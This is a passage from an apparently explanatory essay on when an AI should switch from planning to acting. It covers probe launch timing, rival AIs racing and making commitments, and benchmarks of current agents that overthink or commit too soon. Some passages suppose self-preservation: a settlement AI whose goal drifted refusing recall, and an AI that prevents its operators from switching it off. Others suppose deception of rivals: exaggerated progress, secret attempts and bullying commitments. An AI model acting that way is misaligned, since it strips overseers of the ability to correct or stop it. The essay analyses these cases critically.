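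Kumar and Kokotajlo count carrying out a plan as part of planning, which is an even broader definition than the one used here. One could object that this makes their claim true by definition. They largely accept this, but reply that the claim is a useful way to think about agency and doesn't replace the more detailed lists. The maxim is therefore not new evidence that a real AI would gather resources, but it does explain why a planning phase might look like rapid industrial growth to anyone watching.

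A reader of the essay objects that one could just as easily say that planning serves resource gathering as the reverse, since a better plan lets an agent use resources it couldn't use before. One could answer that agents reach their goals by carrying out plans, but they also reach them by using resources. The objection seems right, but it matters little for timing, because an agent at the start of a long project has reason to build up both plans and resources, whichever we call more basic.

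Kumar and Kokotajlo also consider an agent that prepares forever. They answer that it should instead take any obvious action that leads directly to its goal. This rule doesn't settle when to switch, because the agent still has to compare direct action with more preparation. The investor with a 100-year horizon could always take the obvious step of using its capacity on the goal, but doing so from the start would produce 100 units of value instead of 1,092. Kumar and Kokotajlo also warn that agents may come to value a means such as money for its own sake, because pursuing it has often been useful. An AI like that would go on preparing even if it calculated the best switch point correctly.

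### What the AI can learn only by acting

A few test flights can reveal a mistake that centuries of calculation would miss, as with the dust figure. Building things also exposes faults that may not show in a design, such as a part that works when one is made but fails when a factory has to make a billion.

Robin Hanson argues in *How Planning Helps* that people often plan too much and try too little. He notes that large firms may do better with smaller, more frequent plans, and that software engineers have been moving from designing a whole system in advance to building prototypes quickly. He suspects that people make elaborate plans partly to impress each other or justify themselves.

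But trial and error works only if you record the right things. Hanson therefore thinks planning helps mainly by showing which features of each trial to track, even when nobody can predict which settings will work best. Suppose a probe has ten design features, each with two possible settings. Trying every combination would take 1,024 flights. If planning shows that only three of the features are likely to matter, the AI can try every combination of those three in eight flights.

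Hanson applies the argument to AI safety. He thinks a few people should study the risks early to learn what to monitor, but most of the work should wait until concrete failures occur that people can try to fix. This assumes that the first failures will be small enough to recover from.

The results of a test also have to arrive in time to guide later actions. A test probe that flies ten light years at half the speed of light and reports by radio delivers its full results 30 years after launch. If it flew to the Andromeda galaxy at the same speed, the report would arrive after about 7.5 million years, too late to help with most other launches.

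### The wait calculation

Launching a probe early to learn or gain ground runs into the incentive trap, because a later probe may overtake it. Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) considers a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away, which would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres a second. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his answer that, if growth continues at about 1.4 per cent a year, travellers should leave in about 635 years, when the journey will take 145 years.

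These figures fit a speed that doubles about every century. If speed doubles every $h$ years, the best time to leave is when the trip would take $h/\ln 2$ years. That is about 72 years in the earlier example, where speed doubled every 50 years, and about 144 years here.

| Years until launch | Travel time (years) | Years until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
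| 500 | 375 | 875 |
| 638 | 144 | 782 |
| 800 | 47 | 847 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1,012 |

The starting speed affects how long to wait but not how fast the probe should be when it leaves. When Kennedy (2013) repeated the calculation with a starting speed about ten times lower, the best wait rose to 967 years, but the journey still took 144 years.

The growth rate matters much more. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* compares a steam locomotive of 1804 with the Voyager 1 spacecraft and finds that top speeds doubled every 15 years. At that rate, waiting stops helping once a trip takes less than about 22 years, and the best wait before leaving for Barnard's Star would fall to roughly 137 years. The paper doesn't claim that this growth will continue.

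Leaving early is wasted effort if a faster probe arrives first and the early one has achieved nothing by then. But growth may stop. If it stopped in year 300, a probe that left then would arrive in year 1,800, while one that waited until year 638 would arrive in year 2,138. Kennedy says more generally that leaving earlier may be better if growth rates change. He also thinks it's a mistake to wait for a sudden breakthrough, because discoveries are part of ordinary growth and rarely change its rate.

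Kennedy's calculation assumes that engines improve whether or not anyone launches. A reader of the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams questions this with an example from computing. In 1982, he ran a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and a $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours. He could have waited for the faster computer, but only because other people were building and buying the slower ones that led to it. If everyone had waited, progress would have stopped. A lone AI has nobody else to do this work, so it has to build slower engines itself to learn how to make better ones.

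But it needn't send them all the way to another star. Centauri Dreams (2010) reports that the propulsion researcher Marc Millis, who coined the term "incessant obsolescence", recommends cycles of short, affordable investigations into questions people can hope to answer now. These teach most of what a mission would, without launching one that may be obsolete before it arrives.

### Slow probes that pay for fast ones

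An early launch can also provide resources for research. Suppose one fully developed solar system would need 10,000 years of research to develop a fast probe. The AI already has slow probes that fly at 1 per cent of light speed, and it sends them to ten stars, the furthest ten light years away. Each settlement takes 100 years to build up after its probe arrives. By year 1,100, all eleven systems are doing this research, and they finish in about year 1,900.

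Suppose the fast probes travel at half the speed of light and leave home in year 1,900. They will overtake the slow probes on the way to any star more than about 19 light years away. Slow probes sent to closer stars get there first, and the ten settlements save about 8,000 years of research. Slow probes sent further would be wasted, unless the AI was destroyed before it could launch the fast ones.

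The saving depends on dividing the research among settlements, and a message from one to another may take ten years to arrive. If every step has to wait for the previous one, the settlements add little. If the research needs only 500 years, the AI will finish it before the nearest settlement, 4.3 light years away, can contribute.

So the AI may switch from planning to acting at a different time for each distance. It might send slow probes to the nearest stars while still working on the engine for probes to other galaxies, where a slightly higher speed justifies a very long wait.

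### Acting while the clock runs

Robots face a similar problem on a timescale of minutes. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that may start acting before they have a complete plan. A self-driving car should move out of the way of a reversing truck immediately and work out the rest of its route later. A robot cook may need to boil water before it has decided how to make the rest of the meal.

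Suppose a robot has to serve dinner in 60 minutes. It needs 25 minutes to plan, 20 to boil the water and 30 to finish cooking. If it plans first, dinner is 15 minutes late. If it puts the water on immediately and plans while the water heats, dinner is ready after 55 minutes.

Coles and colleagues treat starting an action as irreversible, because it rules out every plan that begins differently. Their rule compares the robot's chance of success if it acts now, if it waits for a complete plan, and if it first does one more computation. If these chances are 60, 40 and 65 per cent, acting now is better than waiting, but the robot should do the extra computation first. It should act only when no further computation is worth the delay.

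Applying the rule exactly takes too long. Even when Coles and colleagues allow only one early action and one informative computation, the work grows with the fourth power of the number of candidate plans, so doubling the candidates multiplies it by 16. Their working planner uses rough estimates instead. It acts early only if the estimated benefit passes a threshold and it has already explored what might follow from the action. At half that threshold, it considers only plans that begin with the action but doesn't yet carry the action out.

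Coles and colleagues tested the planner on problems from a robot logistics competition, with one to three robots. When the simulated processor was slow, the planner solved more problems by acting early than by finishing the plan first. This advantage shrank as the processor got faster. They think finishing the plan first could work better with a fast enough processor, because an early action may commit the robot to a worse course. An AI with a solar system's computers and no deadline is closer to the fast case, so time pressure gives it little reason to act on an unfinished plan.

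A powerful AI might still act early to reduce how much planning it has to do. Ten actions with three possible outcomes each can unfold in 59,049 ways. Once the AI takes the first action and sees the result, it has only a third as many left to consider. *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (Dearden, 2013) found that alternating between search and action in this way led to nearly optimal behaviour with much less computation than other approaches.

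An agent that starts acting before it finishes planning may discover a need too late. *Planning for Contingencies* notes that interleaving planning and acting avoids work on situations that never arise but loses some advantages of planning ahead. For example, if the AI launches a probe before considering that its destination might be dusty, the probe may not have the shield it needs there.

The AI could also plan and act at the same time. *Hybrid Planning for Dynamic Multimodal Stochastic Shortest Paths* (2019) describes a system in which one layer carries out the current plan while another works on the next. If the current plan fails, the system stops and waits for a new one. This works for a robot that can stop in a corridor, but a probe travelling between galaxies would keep moving while it waited.

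### Choosing the first steps

The AI can judge each possible first step by how easily it could undo it and how soon it would learn something useful:

| First step | How hard it is to undo | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the route with telescopes | Easy, since the AI can reuse the material | Where the dust is, within years |
| Store an inactive backup of itself | Easy, since the AI can erase it | Little, but it makes waiting safer |
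| Fly a test probe that can't copy itself | The AI loses one probe | How well the shield and electronics last, within decades |
| Settle a nearby star | Hard, once the settlement has its own industry | How well copying and building work elsewhere, within centuries |
| Send self-copying probes to other galaxies | Nearly impossible after they arrive | Little for millions of years |

This suggests a policy between launching everything and only planning. The AI takes the first three steps straight away, because they give it information or protect what it has, and they close off very few options. It delays the last step until further planning would add little. The backup may be especially valuable. If it cut the yearly hazard from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the AI could plan for ten times as long at the same total risk.

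Small trials can be worthwhile even when the AI can't reverse them. In the earlier launch case, launching everything at once was worth 4 and finding out first was worth 7. Suppose the AI launches 1 per cent of the fleet, learns whether the design works, and launches the rest only if it does. The expected utility is

$$0.01 \times 4 + 0.99 \times 7 = 6.97,$$

almost as high as with a free and perfect study.

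This works only if the damage from a flawed trial stays small. If one flawed self-copying probe would eventually ruin as much as the whole fleet, the trial is worth only 4, no more than launching everything. The AI should therefore remove the test probe's ability to copy itself, and test copying separately, somewhere it can destroy the copies.

### Steps that are hard to take back

Settling nearby stars is the most doubtful part of the policy. The settlements would speed up research and survive a disaster at home, but each would need an AI to run it. *P₂B* implies that this AI would have reason to protect itself, gather resources and guard its goal. As long as its goal matched the original AI's, it would presumably obey an order to stop. The original would be most likely to want to recall an AI whose goal had drifted during a few centuries apart, but that AI would have a reason to refuse.

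A probe on a long journey is easier to stop, because a faster one has more time to catch it. The formula for when a delay brings an earlier arrival also gives the latest time at which the AI can send a faster probe to stop the first. If a probe leaves for Andromeda at half the speed of light, another at 99 per cent of light speed can leave almost 2.5 million years later and still get there first. At the same speeds, the AI has less than ten years to send the second probe if the destination is a star ten light years away. The nearest settlements, which help most with research, are therefore the hardest to stop before they begin.

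But if the AI expects to have faster probes later, the slow ones add little unless it is destroyed, because the fast ones will arrive first. If it is destroyed, nobody would be left to correct the slow probes, and they would fill another galaxy according to whatever the AI valued when they left. An AI that still hoped to learn from a long reflection would have to decide whether filling that galaxy according to its present values would be better than leaving it empty.

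A step can also be reversible for the AI but not for anyone else. If it took Mercury apart to build solar collectors, it could later use the material for something else, but people who wanted the planet left alone would have lost it. An AI that prevented its operators from switching it off would keep its own options open by removing one of theirs. If it planned on behalf of those people, it would have to count the choices they lost as well as the ones it kept. Many small steps, each reversible by itself, could also add up to a change that nobody could undo.

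The AI could design its settlements to stop growing unless they received a fresh signal from home every thousand years. This would limit the damage from a flaw or a change of mind, if the mechanism kept working and the settlements didn't disable it. But it would also make the settlements less useful as insurance against disaster, because they would stop growing if the AI were destroyed and its signals ended.

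## How do rivals change the timing?

An AI that delays launching its probes while it plans assumes that the stars will still be free later. If a second AI wants the same stars, that rival may take them first. Each AI then has a reason for pre-emption, which means acting early in case the other does.

### A duel between planners

Suppose two AIs want the same prize, and each can make one attempt to take it. After $t$ years of planning, an attempt succeeds with probability

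$$q(t) = 1 - 0.8\,e^{-0.1t}.$$

The first to act takes everything if it succeeds. If it fails, its rival sees the failure and can keep planning until the rival is almost certain to win.

If both intended to act in year 44, each would gain by acting in year 43 instead, then in year 42, and so on. This stops only when going first is no better than going second. An AI that goes first in year $t$ wins with probability $q(t)$. One that lets its rival go first wins if the rival fails, which has probability $1 - q(t)$. Each therefore acts when $q$ reaches one half, after

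$$t^* = 10\ln 1.6 \approx 4.7 \text{ years}.$$

A lone AI with the same curve and a loss rate of 0.1 per cent a year would wait about 44 years and then be 99 per cent likely to succeed. Adding that loss rate to the duel only shortens the wait from 4.7 years to about 4.5.

The rivals needn't be equally good. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) describes two duellists who walk towards each other with one shot each. Both should fire when their chances of hitting add up to one. By the same rule, if one AI's plan improves twice as fast as the other's, both should act after only 3.2 years, and the faster planner then wins 58 per cent of the time.

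Aldous and Bruss also note that a duellist would like his opponent to think him more skilled than he is, because the opponent will then fire too early. An AI could likewise exaggerate its progress to provoke a rival into a premature attempt.

*A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize* (Alpern and Howard, 2017) says that mathematicians at the RAND Corporation began the first extensive study of such games of timing in 1948. In a *silent* duel, neither side knows whether the other has fired, so neither can wait for the other to miss. The best strategy is to choose the moment partly at random. Alpern and Howard show that when $n$ equal rivals share the prize if all of them fail, each may act at any time after its chance of success reaches $1/(n+1)$. On the curve above, each of two AIs may therefore act at any time after 1.8 years, while each of four may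 act immediately.

### When a failed attempt does damage

In the open duel, the race wastes almost nothing, because a failed attempt leaves the prize intact. A flawed fleet of self-copying probes might ruin much of it. If a share $s$ of the prize survives a failed attempt, going second is worth $(1-q)s$, and each AI acts when

$$q = \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

If we ignore the loss from waiting, this gives:

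| Prize left after a failure | Each AI acts after | Chance that the first attempt succeeds | Share of the prize that either AI secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.7 years | 50% | 100% |
| Half | 1.8 years | 33% | 67% |
| A quarter | At once | 20% | 40% |
| None | At once | 20% | 20% |

The AIs hurry most when failure does the most damage, because the one that waits may find nothing left to win.

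Having similar goals doesn't change the dates in this model. If each AI valued the other's success at 90 per cent of its own, it would gain much less by going first, but the gain would begin at the same moment. A much smaller penalty would then deter either of them.

### Why firms buy too early

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, found the same pressure in business. Two firms can adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. Each wants to wait for a lower price, but the first to adopt earns extra profit until the other follows. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, explains that firms adopt so early that leading is worth no more than following. By then, competition has eroded the value of being able to wait.

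Fudenberg and Tirole also found an exception. If the gain from pre-emption is small enough, both firms can adopt late. In Steg's version of this condition, adopting together on the late date must be worth at least as much to each firm as going first at any earlier time. Neither firm then gains by going first, so nobody has to enforce the delay. The duelling AIs don't meet this condition. If they waited 44 years and split the prize, each would get about 47 per cent of the attainable value, while an AI that acted alone just before then could expect about 95 per cent.

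Rivalry can also make agents wait too long. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) explains that in a war of attrition, waiting harms both players, but the one that waits longer wins the prize. If the first probe would show everyone how much dust lay along the route, each AI might hold back and hope the other would risk a probe.

### Racing for the stars

Acting first matters less in space, where whoever arrives first gets the prize. Sandberg imagines two groups starting from the same place and wanting the same stars. He assumes that neither can profitably seize what the other has settled, because the defender could destroy it first. If each group can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins everything. It sends probes as heavy as its rival's to the same destinations and uses its extra energy to make them faster.

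The poorer group could concentrate on a few good targets. If a group makes a share $f$ of its matter into probes and converts the rest perfectly into launch energy, the probes travel at

$$v = c\sqrt{1 - f^2}.$$

Reducing $f$ from 50 to 10 per cent raises the speed from 87 to 99.5 per cent of light speed. But the richer group can do the same if it finds out, so the poorer one needs secrecy. Once both groups reach the highest speed their probes can survive, extra resources no longer help them arrive sooner. Either group may then gamble on probes that will probably fail.

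Sandberg suggests that rational rivals might wait until their technology is mature, because a small gain in speed makes up for a long delay on a distant trip. But the richer group would win that race, so the poorer one has a reason to launch early in secret.

A group can also win by gathering resources before it launches. In Sandberg's example, group 1 has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and sends probes straight to a target 200 light years away, which they reach in 240 years. Group 2 would take 361 years if it did the same, but it can arrive in 214 years if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch. To win, it has to gather for between 7 and 40 years. Group 1 could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

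A nearby rival gives the AI a strong reason to take the closest stars soon, but much less reason to rush its probes to distant galaxies. Christiano similarly guesses that early speed matters mainly for nearby stars, if whoever reaches a star first keeps it.

Alien civilisations would matter too, even if they were very far away. Suppose they arise $D$ light years apart on average, expand at a fraction $f$ of light speed, and keep whatever they reach first. Two that start together meet halfway, at a distance of $D/2$. If one starts a year late, the border moves $f/2$ light years towards it. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the latecomer loses a share of about

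$$3 \times \frac{f/2}{D/2} = \frac{3f}{D}.$$

This is Ord's rough estimate of the loss from a year's delay. If $D$ is a billion light years and $f$ is close to 1, the loss is about one part in 300 million, about 15 times the loss from cosmic expansion alone. It would reach one in a million only if civilisations were about 3 million light years apart. Ord thinks we are more likely to be alone in the reachable universe.

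Even with these rivals, there would be time for research. At half the speed of light and the same spacing, a 0.1 per cent increase in speed would move the border outwards by about 0.05 per cent and add 0.15 per cent to the volume, enough to justify a delay of about a million years.

### Commitment races

Sometimes an agent can win without acting at all, by making a binding commitment before its rival does. Suppose two AIs dispute a group of 100 galaxies, and each can offer to share or claim nearly everything. If both claim, they fight and destroy what they were fighting over. The first number in each cell is A's payoff:

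| | B shares | B claims |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 50, 50 | 10, 90 |
| **A claims** | 90, 10 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken, like two drivers speeding towards each other to see who swerves first. If A rewrites its own code so that it can only claim and never share, and B learns this, A wins, because B does better to accept 10 than to fight and get 0.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents that consider only consequences are open to this kind of pressure. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. When two such agents interact, each therefore wants to commit first. Here, committing first means committing before learning what the other has committed to, perhaps by predicting its reasoning. This order needn't match the order in clock time.

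Thinking longer can then be a disadvantage. If B keeps thinking and discovers that A has committed, B gives in, whereas if B had committed without knowing this, A might have given in. Good's theorem about free information doesn't apply, because A's behaviour depends on what it expects B to learn.

But each AI may commit without knowing whether the other has. If the other AI has a probability $p$ of committing, an early commitment is worth $90(1-p)$ galaxies, while staying flexible is worth $10p + 50(1-p)$. Committing is better whenever $p$ is below 80 per cent. If each AI commits with exactly that probability, they fight 64 per cent of the time, and each gets 18 galaxies on average instead of the 50 it would get by sharing.

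AIs that commit early may end up in conflict even if they have good intentions. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs each think briefly about game theory and then commit to punishing bullies. Because they have slightly different ideas of a fair demand, they go to war when they meet years later.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing 100 galaxies, but B can use at most 60. The *Nash bargaining solution* picks the division with the highest product of gains, which is 50 each. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same proportion of the most it could get, which is 62.5 for A and 37.5 for B. If A has committed to the second rule and B to the first, their demands add up to 112.5. They fight over 12.5 galaxies, though either division would have been far better for both than fighting.

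Kokotajlo argues that even an AI clever enough to be dangerous may not foresee this problem, because the race rewards agents for committing before they are wise enough to see it. Threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people, but an AI could make its threats more credible by altering its code, and it might have less reason to protect its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is serious.

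*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence could escape a commitment race by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from leading to disaster.

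### Committing without a crash

An AI could make a *conditional commitment* to share if its rival makes the same promise, and to claim if the rival doesn't. If both do this and can inspect each other's code, they get 50 each. This removes the reward for claiming first, but the AIs have to agree on what counts as sharing. Without that agreement, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky AIs could both make sincere conditional commitments and still fight.

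*Commitments open to revision* would help rivals avoid conflicting commitments. Under one proposal, every commitment has a waiting period before it becomes binding. When the period ends, the AI that made the commitment confirms or withdraws it, and can make that choice depend on what others have done. Two AIs that had announced conflicting claims would discover the conflict before either claim became binding. But they might then race over the decision to confirm, and the protocol can't protect anyone from an AI that has already bound itself outside it.

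A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how agents carry out their strategies so that everyone ends up at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. For example, the AIs might replace a real war with a simulated one and accept its result. Suppose each AI then gets 5 galaxies from a fight instead of 0. If they commit as often as before, each can expect 21.2 galaxies instead of 18.

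However, a milder war may also lead the AIs to take more risks. Each now does better by committing as long as the other's probability of committing is below 89 per cent. If both commit with that probability, each can expect only 14.4 galaxies, less than it could expect when war would have destroyed everything. Making war milder is a safe improvement only if the AIs bargain as though war were still as bad as before.

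Early commitments can also rule out such improvements. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls this "lock-out" and aims to study its causes. It also recommends keeping the option open. An AI that hasn't settled on a bargaining strategy could at least avoid commitments that would prevent it from adopting an improvement later. The agenda acknowledges that its proposals might backfire.

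### Letting AIs compete while people think

In 2021, Christiano proposed decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, building infrastructure, campaigning and fighting. He worries that competition pushes people to rely on whichever AI is available first and to adopt whatever ideas spread most easily.

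Rivals could pause competition while they deliberate, but they would also have to stop any economic growth that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano suggests letting competition continue while keeping it from affecting deliberation. Each group would have an AI that protected the group and gathered resources for it. The people would think at their own pace and later tell the AI how to use those resources. So the AIs could immediately start taking steps that are useful for almost any goal, while the people were still planning.

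This works only if the AIs do what their group wants, since an AI with other goals would become one more competitor. Even then, competition could affect deliberation, because rivals can use the conversations people learn from to manipulate them. And if competition moves faster than negotiation, it may be clear who has won before the groups agree on anything. Christiano suggests a quick minimal agreement, such as isolating both groups from news of the competition until they reach a fuller agreement.

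A reader also objected that in a strange enough situation, an AI may not know what its operators would want, and that finding out would require the deliberation they were trying to keep separate.

Wei Dai objected that competition may have kept human deliberation on track. In his view, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies were conquered or adopted them to avoid conquest. Without such pressure, standards might drift as randomly as clothing fashions.

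Christiano agreed that competition weeds out some bad ways of thinking, and had listed this as a drawback of his proposal. But he saw little evidence that permanent decline would be widespread. Dai replied that nobody can observe the far future, pointed to what he considered severe decline already under way, and asked how people would "snap out of" bad ideas.

Dai and Christiano made very different rough estimates of how much potential value bad deliberation could lose. Dai thought it could easily be more than half. Christiano guessed 10 per cent from easily avoidable failures and another 10 per cent from harder ones, and thought competition might halve only the first figure. But even the 5 per cent that competition might save equals the loss from about 50 million years of delay, at his estimate of a billionth lost per year. If he is right, it could be worth spending a long time finding another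 way to catch those errors.

Christiano was most worried that people would lock in a poor view before they had time to correct it. He was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitments that AI might make possible, which would also help slow a commitment race.

### What an agreement would need

To deliberate safely, rivals need assurance that nobody can win by acting first. Suppose the duelling AIs agree to plan for 44 years and then split the prize. Either could break the agreement with a secret attempt. If its rival catches it in time, it gets nothing. The chance of being caught has to be high enough to make cheating worse than waiting for half:

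| Year of the secret attempt | Chance of being caught that deters it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 44 | 50% |

The temptation to try for the prize grows as the AIs' plans improve, so monitoring has to become stricter towards the end. If an attempt damaged the prize even when the rival caught it, the AIs would also need a way to prevent attempts.

Distance makes coordination among rivals harder. An AI ten light years away wouldn't see a launch until ten years later, and any response would take more than another ten years to arrive. Sandberg warns that rivals can't enforce coordination over large distances, and that major waste may follow if they haven't agreed on good rules before losing contact. The best time for an agreement is therefore before anyone leaves the solar system.

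Rivals may not yet know enough to divide the universe fairly. Christiano suggests they could agree on a process for deciding later, which could take account of discoveries about space travel. He expects strong global coordination before large-scale settlement. His best guess is that people would make quick agreements to protect those who wanted to deliberate slowly, perhaps for years or decades, though he thinks this is unlikely to be exactly right.

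More openness can speed up a race. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Mariotti and Levy, 2025) models rivals who learn about a project before deciding whether to invest in it. When they are more likely to keep their findings private, they wait for stronger evidence and invest later. The paper recommends reducing winner-takes-all competition first and regulating transparency only once competition is mild enough. Rival AIs may therefore need a credible promise to share the prize before a rule that they publish every failed test.

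### One dominant agent

On the curve in the duel, an AI with no possible rival could wait 44 years instead of 4.7. *The Polarity Problem* calls a future shaped by a single superintelligence *unipolar* and one shaped by several *multipolar*. A unipolar future would solve the timing problem only for the AI that was already dominant. If several AIs could each become dominant, each would have a reason to seek dominance before finishing its plan.

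Even an AI secure from rivals would lose something by waiting, because galaxies would still drift out of reach, a fault could destroy it, and the people it was meant to help could die. On the same curve, it should act after about 12 years if its loss rate were 3 per cent a year. It would also have no competitor to expose its mistakes.

An AI that starts without rivals might later face one. If the goal of a distant settlement it founded drifted from its own, the AI would be in a race with that settlement.

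## How well do current AI systems judge when to stop planning?

Current AI agents choose between thinking and acting many times in a single task. Most of them run on large language models, which produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and can write out their reasoning before they answer. An agent reasons, takes an action such as running a program, reads the result, and then reasons again.

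Users can usually adjust how much a model reasons. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models have effort settings from "none" to "max", and Anthropic's Claude models have settings from "low" to "max". At a given setting, the model still determines how much to write before each action.

An AI system can misjudge when to plan in three ways. It can think for too long, which wastes computation and sometimes spoils a good answer. It can act before it has learned enough about the problem. Or it can plan at the wrong moments, for example by replacing a plan that was working.

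### What extra effort adds

The newest models usually do better when they think more. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on large companies' data tasks, gives these average scores over 210 tasks:

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |

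Opus 5.5 gains 17 points from the first increase in effort and only 4 from the last. Sonnet 5.5 gains about 6 from the first and more than 11 from the last, so a user who judged Sonnet 5.5 by the first increase would stop raising the effort too early.

Extra thinking also had diminishing returns for Claude Opus 5 on the 180 tasks in *Mine Odyssey* (2026). Raising the effort setting from low to max increased its success rate from 35.0 to 50.6 per cent but used 3.4 times as many tokens. Going from low to medium added about 1.6 percentage points per 10,000 extra tokens, while going from high to max added about 0.6.

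These averages hide some losses. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares eight models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents. At the highest effort, every model failed some tasks it had solved at the lowest. Chance could explain part of this, because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Waste is a clearer problem, since the models used more computation at high effort even on tasks they could already solve at low effort.

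In *Reveree* (2026), a test of how well AI models reverse-engineer software, an Opus model's success rate fell from 51.7 per cent at low effort to 48.3 at high and 44.8 at extra-high. These rates match 15, 14 and 13 successes in 29 attempts, so the decline may be due to chance. Two OpenAI models did best at their highest effort setting.

### When longer thinking spoils the answer

Stronger evidence of harm comes from tasks designed to provoke it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on very simple questions with distracting material in the middle. A typical question says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have (the answer is always two).

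On 2,500 such questions, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent. They also let the models choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent for the shortest answers to 30 per cent for the longest.

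The result for Opus 4 is better evidence that longer reasoning itself lowered accuracy, because the researchers controlled the length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy did not fall in this way when they set its reasoning budget, so its long answers may have been long because it was already having trouble with the problems. On ordinary arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

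*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that reasoning models still often reach the right answer, keep reasoning, and then abandon it. These errors come more often from drifting logic or reinterpreting an image than from bad arithmetic. Shorter reasoning did not make them less frequent, so telling a model to be brief doesn't fix the problem.

Stopping each model at the best moment would have greatly improved its results, but only someone who knew the right answer could pick that moment. A fixed limit is a poor substitute because the best moment varies. *DyCon* (2026) reports that the right answer first appears early in some chains of reasoning and late in others. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) finds that the amount of excess reasoning varies considerably between runs.

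In some settings, training can stop longer reasoning from harming performance. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained audio model performed much worse when it reasoned for longer. After the researchers rewarded good reasoning steps as well as right answers, longer reasoning helped. When they also penalised inefficient reasoning, the model did best with only 35 to 40 tokens of it.

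### Thinking in place of looking

An agent that thinks for too long may also be failing to check its beliefs against the world. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 19 models that tried to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. It defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should have sought or used feedback from its environment.

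Claude 3.5 Sonnet read about 4,000 records of these attempts and scored each from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether the repair had worked. Four experts also scored 20 of the records, and their scores agreed closely with the model's. Models specially trained to reason averaged 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others. Among the reasoning models, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. This doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, because weaker models may both overthink more and succeed at fewer repairs.

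The score also combines different failures. Some agents wrote ever more elaborate plans and did little, which Cuadron and colleagues call analysis paralysis. Others relied on imagined results and acted or stopped too soon. They issued a string of commands without waiting to see whether the first had worked, or gave up because they predicted failure. Less time to think would not obviously help these agents. OpenAI's o1 scored slightly worse for overthinking at low effort (2.8) than at high effort (2.4).

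Letting o1 call tools through a built-in format seemed to help more. Its success rate rose from 29.1 to 47.7 per cent and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. On another benchmark, the same change raised its success rate only from 36 to 41 per cent, so the format probably doesn't explain all of the first improvement.

In 2026, more reasoning still can't make up for poor observation. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets 85 visual problems, including counting tasks. Moving GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its extra-high setting increased the cost per problem almost a hundredfold, but accuracy rose only from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent, or about seven more problems solved. Spending 31 times as much per problem did not improve the newer Claude Fable 5's accuracy. The models were reasoning without evidence that they had failed to extract from the images.

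### Acting too soon

Researchers use "underthinking" for more than one problem. In *SteadyThought* (2026), it means dropping a promising line of thought for a new one, which can make the reasoning longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that wrong answers contained 225 per cent more tokens and 418 per cent more switches between lines of thought than correct ones. Acting too soon is a different problem, in which an agent commits itself before it has explored enough.

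This failure is hard to spot because an agent may settle on a mistaken reading of its task and then act on it coherently, with no error message or crash to reveal the mistake (*When Agents Commit Too Soon*, 2026).

Strong models still commit to an approach too early on long tasks. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agents ran real experiments on open research questions. The agents had explored too little in trial runs, so the researchers made them wait 48 hours before writing their papers, unless another AI agent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, because the rule could make them spend more time before committing but couldn't make them use that time well.

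The same behaviour appears in much simpler choices. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents delegated work to one of two partners over 50 rounds, and one partner was better than the other. In 30 runs per model, the agents usually settled on one partner within a few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that keeps trying the less familiar option reliably found the better partner.

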